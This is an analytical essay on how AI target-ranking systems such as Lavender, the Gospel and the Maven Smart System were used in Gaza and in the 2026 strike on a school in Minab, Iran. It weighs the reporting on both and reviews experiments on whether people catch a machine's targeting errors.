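Ranking software scores every person or building in its data, including targets that human planners sometimes leave out because a minister might refuse them. Somebody then decides how far down the ranking to strike. Israel's armed forces reportedly found targets this way in the Gaza Strip after 7 October 2023, when attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages.

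Software of this kind is a decision-support system. It finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The Maven Smart System, which American forces use, is another example.

### From data to a ranked list

Before using software to produce a target list, people must decide which classes of person or object their forces may lawfully attack, as Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. In Gaza, the Israeli military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, regardless of rank.

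Those members wear no uniform that reliably sets them apart, so analysts look for proxies, which are facts about a person that tend to go with membership but do not themselves make anyone a lawful target. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggested several, including frequent changes of phone or address and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. He wrote under a pen name, and Abraham (2024) identified his post in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news website +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call.

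The builders give the software records of known members of a group. It finds features that these records have in common and looks for them in everyone else. One feature means little, so the software combines them into a score. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the group, and someone who shows nine might have an 80 per cent chance. Somebody then picks a cut-off, and the names that score above it go to a reviewer.

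War can make a feature less useful for predicting membership in an armed group. On 13 October 2023 Israel told 1.1 million people to leave northern Gaza. If a system treated changes of address as suspicious, a feature that had once picked out a few careful militants would now fit much of the population.

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters (all the figures in this example are invented). At a medium cut-off, the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. That puts 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people on the list, so about 26 per cent of those listed are not fighters. The share is this high because there are about 32 non-fighters for every fighter, so wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of them adds thousands of people.

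| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of list that is wrong | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18,000 (60%) | 970 (0.1%) | 5% | 12,000 |
| Medium | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 26% | 3,000 |
| Loose | 29,100 (97%) | 29,100 (3%) | 50% | 900 |

Moving from the medium to the loose cut-off adds 21,500 names, and nine in ten of them are wrong. As with the damage requirements in the nuclear plan, an official might see only a rise from 90 to 97 per cent.

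No calculation can determine which row to use. Wolf describes a dilemma in which wrongly flagging fewer civilians means missing more fighters, and a commander has to weigh one against the other. Choosing the cut-off is a policy decision, like setting a limit on civilian deaths, even though it looks like a technical setting.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has spoken openly about the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings as targets. In a statement on 2 November 2023, it said that the system used automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace". Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a targeting centre set up in 2019 had used AI to generate 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas officers had once produced about 50 a year. At that rate, the centre would have produced 1,100 targets during the eleven-day operation,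 as many as officers had once produced in 22 years.

Both statements appear in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation that also drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One former officer said that a person reviewed every target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. The military told reporters that the Gospel had also reduced civilian casualties, but it is hard to see how outsiders could check that.

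Lavender marks people, and most of the detail about its use comes from Abraham's six sources, unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said it rated nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. Four of them said it had marked about 37,000 people. By their account, about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

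Taken at face value, an error rate of 10 per cent means that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there wrongly. The real number may have been higher, because the sample was a fair test only of the threshold in use when staff drew it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total depended on where they set the threshold. As in the invented example, the names added at a lower threshold were probably much less reliable than the rest.

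+972 Magazine cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender's list at its peak had included all of them, 7,000 other people, or 19 per cent of the list, would also have been on it. Some of those would have belonged to Islamic Jihad, so this is only a rough check.

The 90 per cent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker as a correct result.

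### Is Lavender a list of targets?

In its full reply, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The military also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal definition.

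The denial about prediction seems to conflict with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In footage that Abraham obtained, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the unit already had a scoring system of this type, but it doesn't show how anyone used Lavender in the war.

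The fullest independent check is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Kingsley describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the military's description. But three officers told the newspaper that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because he was listed in it. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

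Both sides could be largely right, because the military's statement mostly concerns what its directives require, while the officers described what their units did under pressure. The accounts conflict over whether commanders authorised the shortcut. Abraham's sources say commanders did, but Kingsley's evidence that practice varied between units fits a loosely enforced rule at least as well as an order to trust the software.

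The question was still open in 2026. Wolf's 2025 article in a peer-reviewed law journal treats the facts as debated and uses Lavender only as an illustration. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) sets the New York Times' reporting beside the military's earlier phrase, "merely tools for analysts", without deciding between them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the evidence points to more concern with speed than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes more confidently that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

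### What did the reviewers add?

Wolf measures a reviewer's contribution by the share of wrongly flagged people the reviewer catches. Reviewers can recheck the data the software used or bring in information it didn't have. Rechecking the data is very difficult in wartime because a score may combine a great many features and nobody has time to retrace them, so at best the reviewer can ask whether the result looks right.

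Some Israeli officers told the New York Times that they would confirm a person as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his own role in Hamas's armed wing. This demanding test brought in new evidence and could catch many of the software's mistakes.

Abraham's sources described a much weaker human check for junior suspects. The reviewer checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and usually did this by listening to a voice. One source, B., said he spent 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

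Checking only a target's sex can do little to correct the invented list of 27,000 fighters and 9,700 others. If a tenth of the people wrongly flagged are women, a perfect check for sex removes 970 names and lowers the share of wrong names from 26 to 24 per cent. A reviewer who caught half of all the wrong names would lower it to 15 per cent. The strict cut-off gives 5 per cent before any review, but it misses 12,000 fighters.

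The check could not catch the mistake B. thought most common. A Hamas member would give his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the bomb would kill that man at home with his family.

Reviewers had so little time for each name because the list was so long. Twenty people working ten hours a day could review 37,000 names in about a day at 20 seconds each, but would need about six months at an hour each. A commander who wants the whole list reviewed within days therefore prevents the reviewers from examining each name carefully.

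The officers who defended the system had some reasonable arguments. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought it made sense to save analysts' time for senior commanders. Wolf also points out that software doesn't necessarily flag more civilians than human analysts would.

The length of the list matters more than the accuracy of each name. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, analysts built cases against a few dozen senior operatives, one at a time. Even a 20 per cent error rate on a list of 50 names would have mistakenly endangered ten people and their families. A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would endanger 3,700 people and their families. The army could hardly have produced the longer list without automation.

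### How the approval rules changed

In 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's armed wing. It killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children, and caused an uproar in Israel and abroad. The following year, when several Hamas leaders, including Mohammed Deif, met in a residential building in Gaza, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb, although planners feared it would be too weak. The leaders escaped. The Israeli journalist Shlomi Eldar, whom +972 Magazine cites, attributes the choice of bomb to the memory of the Shehade bombing. +972 Magazine reports that the army made that choice, so the case is good evidence of restraint but not evidence that ministers imposed it.

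Under later rules, a Level Zero strike could pose no risk to civilians, while strikes at Levels One, Two and Three could kill up to five, ten and twenty civilians respectively. Kingsley reports how these limits changed.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Often no expected deaths; sometimes up to five; rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
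| 8 October | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | Daily limit removed |
| 5 November | Special permission needed to endanger more than 10 in strikes on low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes that deadly, except on the most senior commanders |

Abraham's sources give slightly different figures. One recalled a limit of 20 for junior militants and another recalled 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, which made it very hard to attack anyone whose whole family was at home, and then rose again.

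The limit of 500 a day was the only rule in the table that applied to the total. The military attacked 2,687 targets in the first five days, or about 537 a day, so endangering even one civilian per target would have exceeded the limit. Military officials called the order a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law of war scholar whom the newspaper consulted, feared that officers might read it as a quota to fill, much as Tedder had read Churchill's ceiling in 1944. After 10 October only the limits on single strikes remained. Applied to all 37,000 names, a limit of 20 deaths each would have allowed 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population, though nobody planned that.

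In the first two weeks, the new rules probably did more harm than the software. When Israel tried to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, in 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, an aircraft bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 of his relatives. He had been on Israel's lists for years, so the military did not need a ranking system to find him. During those two weeks, the air force was still working through its pre-war database of vetted targets, and according to Abraham, officers could not yet adopt Lavender's lists automatically.

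People also chose which categories of target to strike. Half the targets in the first five days of the war were what the military calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. +972 Magazine's sources said these strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The military said each of them had a legitimate military target.

### The estimate behind the limit

To apply these limits, officers often estimated the number of people in a house from phone signals, according to Kingsley. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to work out what share of residents had stayed. Officers usually assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours.

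On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If we assume, for illustration, that three-quarters of the neighbourhood had left, the method would have estimated that four people were inside, which would have passed every limit except Level Zero. Two surviving brothers told the New York Times that 52 people were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died.

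American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the method, starting that November. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians, but for several weeks this had little or no effect. The military also rarely tried to count the dead after a strike, so its officers had almost no way to learn how far off their estimates were.

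### Who decided what?

Junior officers made some major decisions. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked people on the lists and alerted an officer when one of them entered his home. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He said people at high levels did not make such decisions.

Military lawyers seem to have moved from reviewing individual targets to approving whole categories. Before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Guardian sources cited in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. An officer whom Abraham calls A. said the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. If he is right, an officer who stayed within the approved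 limit on civilian deaths had little reason to ask a lawyer again. The military rejects this account and says it weighs expected harm and military advantage for each target separately.

The high command made the most important choices. It widened the class of targets, let mid-ranking officers risk 20 deaths, and set and then removed the daily limit. Senior officers also approved some of the deadliest single strikes. To kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths, according to one intelligence source in Abraham's article (copy held by the AI Incident Database).

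The cabinet's role is much less clear. Four officers told the New York Times that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or "sometimes the political leadership". This suggests ministers considered a few individual targets, but does not show which ministers or strikes were involved. Neither investigation shows that the cabinet approved the limit of 20 or Lavender's cut-off, and Kingsley attributes the orders that changed the limits to the military leadership.

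Ministers may still have agreed to the limits in private, or commanders may have taken their cue from ministers' public statements. On 7 October the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, promised to turn the places where Hamas operated into rubble. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, said that Israel was fighting "human animals". In 2008, as the general heading the southern command, Gallant had stressed that Israel warned families before it bombed their homes. Officers can take speeches like these to mean that nobody will object to looser rules, but the speeches don't show who accepted a particular limit.

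The United States required more senior approval than Israel did for strikes expected to kill many civilians. In Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. In the later campaign against the Islamic State, General Peter Gersten needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15. Under the Israeli order of 7 October 2023, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to kill 20.

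## Why did an Iranian school stay on the American target list in 2026?

American forces used targeting software on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That morning, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood at a fixed address, so identifying it required no guesswork, unlike Lavender's scores in Gaza, which were guesses about who was a fighter. But American records had wrongly listed the address as a military building for years.

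The Pentagon has not published the findings of its internal inquiry, so most of the detail comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on people involved in the inquiry.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images and other surveillance. Staff use it to choose targets and coordinate the operation that follows. In earlier conflicts, they needed hours to draw up a list of proposed targets and match it to the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, staff did much of that work in several minutes.

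American officials have confirmed only the outline of how AI was used in targeting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of data and that humans decided what to attack and when. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, officials also confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role at Minab. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the same question on 12 March, and the Pentagon would not answer it publicly.

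The Washington Post reported in March that Maven generated and ranked targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* compares the process to ordering a takeaway from a menu of suggestions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven, and The Decoder repeats a claim that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

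"Suggested" could mean that the model found new targets in raw intelligence, or that it sorted and summarised entries that analysts had written years before. The second seems closer to what happened at Minab, because staff loaded that site into Maven from existing records. Nobody has shown that Claude processed the Minab entry. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran. Amnesty International USA criticised this answer for shifting the blame to an unnamed human.

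Intelligence analysts supplied the records that went into Maven. Targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed its output, and crews launched the missiles. No published evidence shows that software alone decided to attack the school.

### A school inside an old base

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article that relays more of Bloomberg's findings.

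Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) partly supports this, placing the school and the base within the same walled compound. Some of the pupils were the children of Guard officers who worked there. Others were local children, many of them probably from the Baluch minority that makes up most of the town. But being next to a base does not make a school a military target. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" of the missiles, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

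In 2019 an American analyst noticed and recorded the changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Staff later reviewed the database entry several times without correcting its description of the building as a Guard facility. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts.

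The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. That is hard to reconcile with the picture from 2018, since a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show a playground. Or the reviewers may have seen the playground but mistaken it for a base because the file led them to expect one.

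Schools belong on the no-strike list, which should have been a second safeguard. But the 2009 rules allowed Central Command to generate that list automatically from codes in the database. If it did, a single entry miscoding the school as a Guard facility would have made it a possible target and also kept it off the no-strike list.

### The warnings

The Pentagon's target-development platform alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, so someone could have caught the error without knowing anything about Minab. Three sources told CNN that senior officers repeatedly ignored these alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two sources attributed the decision to "expediency", a rush to supply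 targets for the start of the war, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

An alert that a record is old is a much weaker warning than the analyst's note, because it shows only that nobody has checked the record recently. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same alert, most of their records were probably still right, since missile bases and radar stations rarely become schools. A commander who approved them all would have been right nearly every time, but would have had no way to tell which record was wrong.

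### The last days of February

President Donald Trump's government demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf, ranked high on Central Command's list. According to 24ur, staff had a few days for work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. They loaded the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and the system included it among the targets recommended for the first day.

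American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Völkerrechtsblog reports nearly 2,000 in the first four days, which would mean that the pace fell to roughly 330 a day over the next three. The two counts may not cover exactly the same forces, but the pace was clearly much higher on the first day.

Before the final decision, staff asked whether the Minab site was a lawful target, whether there was enough intelligence, and whether planners had taken reasonable steps to reduce the danger to civilians. The answer to all three was yes. Investigators later found that confidence in the site's identity had been high at every stage. That confidence was weak evidence that the identification was correct if everyone had relied on the same record, as reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

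Nobody from the civilian-harm team looked at the site. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that someone had also decided to leave the team out of planning. The team's review had become routine but was not compulsory. If looking up each target on a recent satellite picture took 15 minutes (an invented figure), one person would need about six working weeks to check 1,000 targets, while ten people would need about three days.

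It is uncertain whether such a review would have raised doubts about Minab. But the team's job included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so someone would have had a reason to check an ordinary map, which showed the school.

### How many people died?

The strike came at about 10.45 a.m., an hour after the war began, according to Amnesty International (2026). Iran had shut down the internet, which kept Amnesty from speaking directly to the victims' families, and published tolls differ.

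Cohen cites Iranian state media, while Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats a figure Iranian authorities gave the New York Times. The Indian news site ABP Live cites a United Nations report. The most detailed breakdown comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman quoted by the Iranian agency Mehr News in *اعتراف آمریکایی‌ها به قتل‌عام کودکان میناب*.

| Origin of the figure | All deaths | Children |
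|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Massie | at least 156 | 120 pupils |
| United Nations report | at least 168 | no separate figure |
| Iranian authorities | at least 175 | no exact figure |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The number 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed, so someone may have confused the two. Massie counts 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician at a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. His count of pupils is close to Bloomberg's count of children. A total of 150 to 170 deaths, including at least 120 children, fits most of the evidence.

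### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Central Command officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* traces this to an early American assessment that the missile looked Iranian, which analysts dismissed almost at once. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that Trump then said he was not certain, and later that he would accept the Pentagon's findings. By July he was doubtful again, telling Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he didn't think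 anybody would ever be able to say what happened. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. An independent weapons inspector who examined pictures of fragments for the news site Drop Site thought they all came from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to possess.

The American military normally assesses an important strike in three stages. The first two establish what the weapon hit and how much damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Staff finished the first two stages for Minab within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An American official told him that the separate investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, was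 meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have.

The agency's recent history may have made leaders reluctant. In 2025 its third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the country's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source told Cohen that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat, which would give them a motive but doesn't prove they acted on it.

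The general submitted his findings to Central Command in April. The official who spoke to Cohen attributed the delay since then to a need to look further into failures that went back years. Meanwhile, Central Command let only a handful of officers read the interviews with those involved, although American forces were still bombing Iran and others choosing targets could have learned from the interviews. According to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026), Cooper told a senator in May that his command was not investigating any other report of civilian casualties in Iran.

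In October Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections passed without a report. The Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic. Massie cited Minab that month in articles of impeachment against Hegseth. Members of Congress have also had trouble investigating the strike themselves, because Hegseth ordered in March that nobody help them visit Central Command's bases without his personal approval.

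The United Nations mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at Lamerd, where another strike the same day killed 22 people at a sports complex and in nearby homes. The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

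Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and the mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so in a way that "went beyond negligence". The mission did not need to show that anyone knew the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, senior officers knew from alerts that the records were old and could have ordered new checks, which makes the failure much harder to excuse than mistakenly trusting a record that looked sound.

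### Old records, software or haste?

The wrong record would probably have misled people even without any software. It was already years old when the Pentagon came to depend on Maven, and human reviewers had approved it more than once. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. But the old record explains only how the school became a candidate target, not why it stayed on the list after the alerts.

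The main evidence against the software comes from officials who told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much. It is unclear why these staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. Two people who knew the company's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir may be right about its obligations, but the misplaced trust may still have done harm, because an analyst who thinks the software has checked a record is less likely to check it.

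Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. The check staff had imagined was evidently feasible, and Central Command could have asked for it before the war.

CNN's reporting makes the software explanation look weaker. If the alerts worked and senior officers overrode them, those officers did not err by trusting a machine too much. Both accounts could still be true, with junior staff trusting Maven while their superiors ignored the alerts in the target-development platform. It isn't clear whether Maven showed those alerts to its users. If it didn't, an analyst working in Maven could have mistaken a seven-year-old record for a current one.

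Haste explains the overridden alerts better than anything else, and the political order matters here. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from acting quickly in the middle of a fight, especially when a country chooses to start the operation. The school was not going to move, and nobody in Minab had to be attacked within minutes, unlike a convoy of tanker lorries leaving a depot.

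But the entry had also survived several reviews in the years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry, so haste cannot explain why it stayed on the list that long. A few more weeks in February would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at new pictures. The old record was probably the only cause without which the strike would not have happened. The rush is the most likely reason nobody caught the error at the last chance. Maven's role is harder to determine, and its speed may have mattered more than people's trust in it. Software that produces a list in minutes makes it possible to demand 1,000 targets at short notice, but reviewers still need as long as before to check each one. This whole account relies on unnamed officials, some of whom may work in offices that share the blame.

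### What could a civilian official have seen?

Civilian officials decided to go to war, when to start and that the first attack would be very large. It is unknown who settled on 1,000 targets. Trump's government may have named a number, or it may have asked for an overwhelming attack and left commanders to work out what that meant. The choice of target categories is also only partly clear. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces, and the priority on hitting the Guard's navy followed from that. A year earlier Hegseth had reportedly given commanders more freedom to order air strikes, but no public evidence connects that change to Minab.

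No published account shows that Trump, Hegseth or any other civilian official reviewed the entry for the school. The ordinary rules would not have required them to, because planners believed it was a Guard facility and presumably forecast few or no civilian deaths. Donald Rumsfeld's threshold in Iraq, about 30 expected civilian deaths, would not have triggered a review either. Nor would any lower threshold, unless the estimate counted someone inside as a civilian.

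Reading the whole target list would not have helped Hegseth much. He would have seen one line among more than 1,000, describing a Revolutionary Guard naval site in a town of about 76,000 people. Stimson, by contrast, could object to bombing Kyoto because he had been there.

A civilian official could have found the weakness by asking how many records across the whole list were overdue for checking and how old the images were. Churchill asked his planners questions of this kind in 1941. Senior officers could have answered, because they had received messages about the age of the intelligence, according to Common Dreams' summary of CNN's reporting. The defence secretary could then have held back the overdue targets until somebody had looked at a new image of each, starting with those in towns.

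Iran might have used the extra days to move missiles or disperse its commanders, and an opening attack without the overdue targets might have left more of Iran's forces able to hit back. But a strike on a building that had been in the database for years could have waited until the second day. The public still does not know whether anyone told Hegseth about the alerts, or whether he asked.

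## How well do people catch a machine's targeting errors?

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much before the strike on the school at Minab, but nobody measured how much. Experiments can measure such trust because the experimenter knows which advice is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either error can kill civilians, for example if a reviewer approves a strike on a school because the software lists it as a base, or ignores a correct warning that the base is now a school.

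### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people at a university and then 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then came back without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

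When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent and from 65 to 41 per cent, respectively. Participants changed their answers even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and the instructions had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. They did so almost as often with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box as with a talking humanoid.

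But participants had little else to go on. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. Those who kept their first answers had been more confident in them than those who switched. Participants had no grounds to think the machine was better at the task, which would have made it reasonable to defer when they were half guessing. Unlike an officer with a target folder, they could not ask for another picture, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not a model of real military procedure.

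### Cadets and aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This excessive trust levelled off among those who knew most.

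In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 9 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

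Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent is probably too high, because the analysis seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice when they answered correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer. It is supposed to include only advice that contradicted the first answer. But the cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, or about 524 rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it must include many in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

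### Soldiers and officers

The study closest to real target approval is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They ran two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica they had built of a targeting system in military use. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference disappeared once participants saw more detailed information.

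This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. It is much weaker evidence about whether they catch its errors, because a person can be wary of a system and still approve its worst recommendations. It also doesn't refute the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza, because participants judging invented strikes have no commander asking for more targets. Kahn and colleagues, however, think reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

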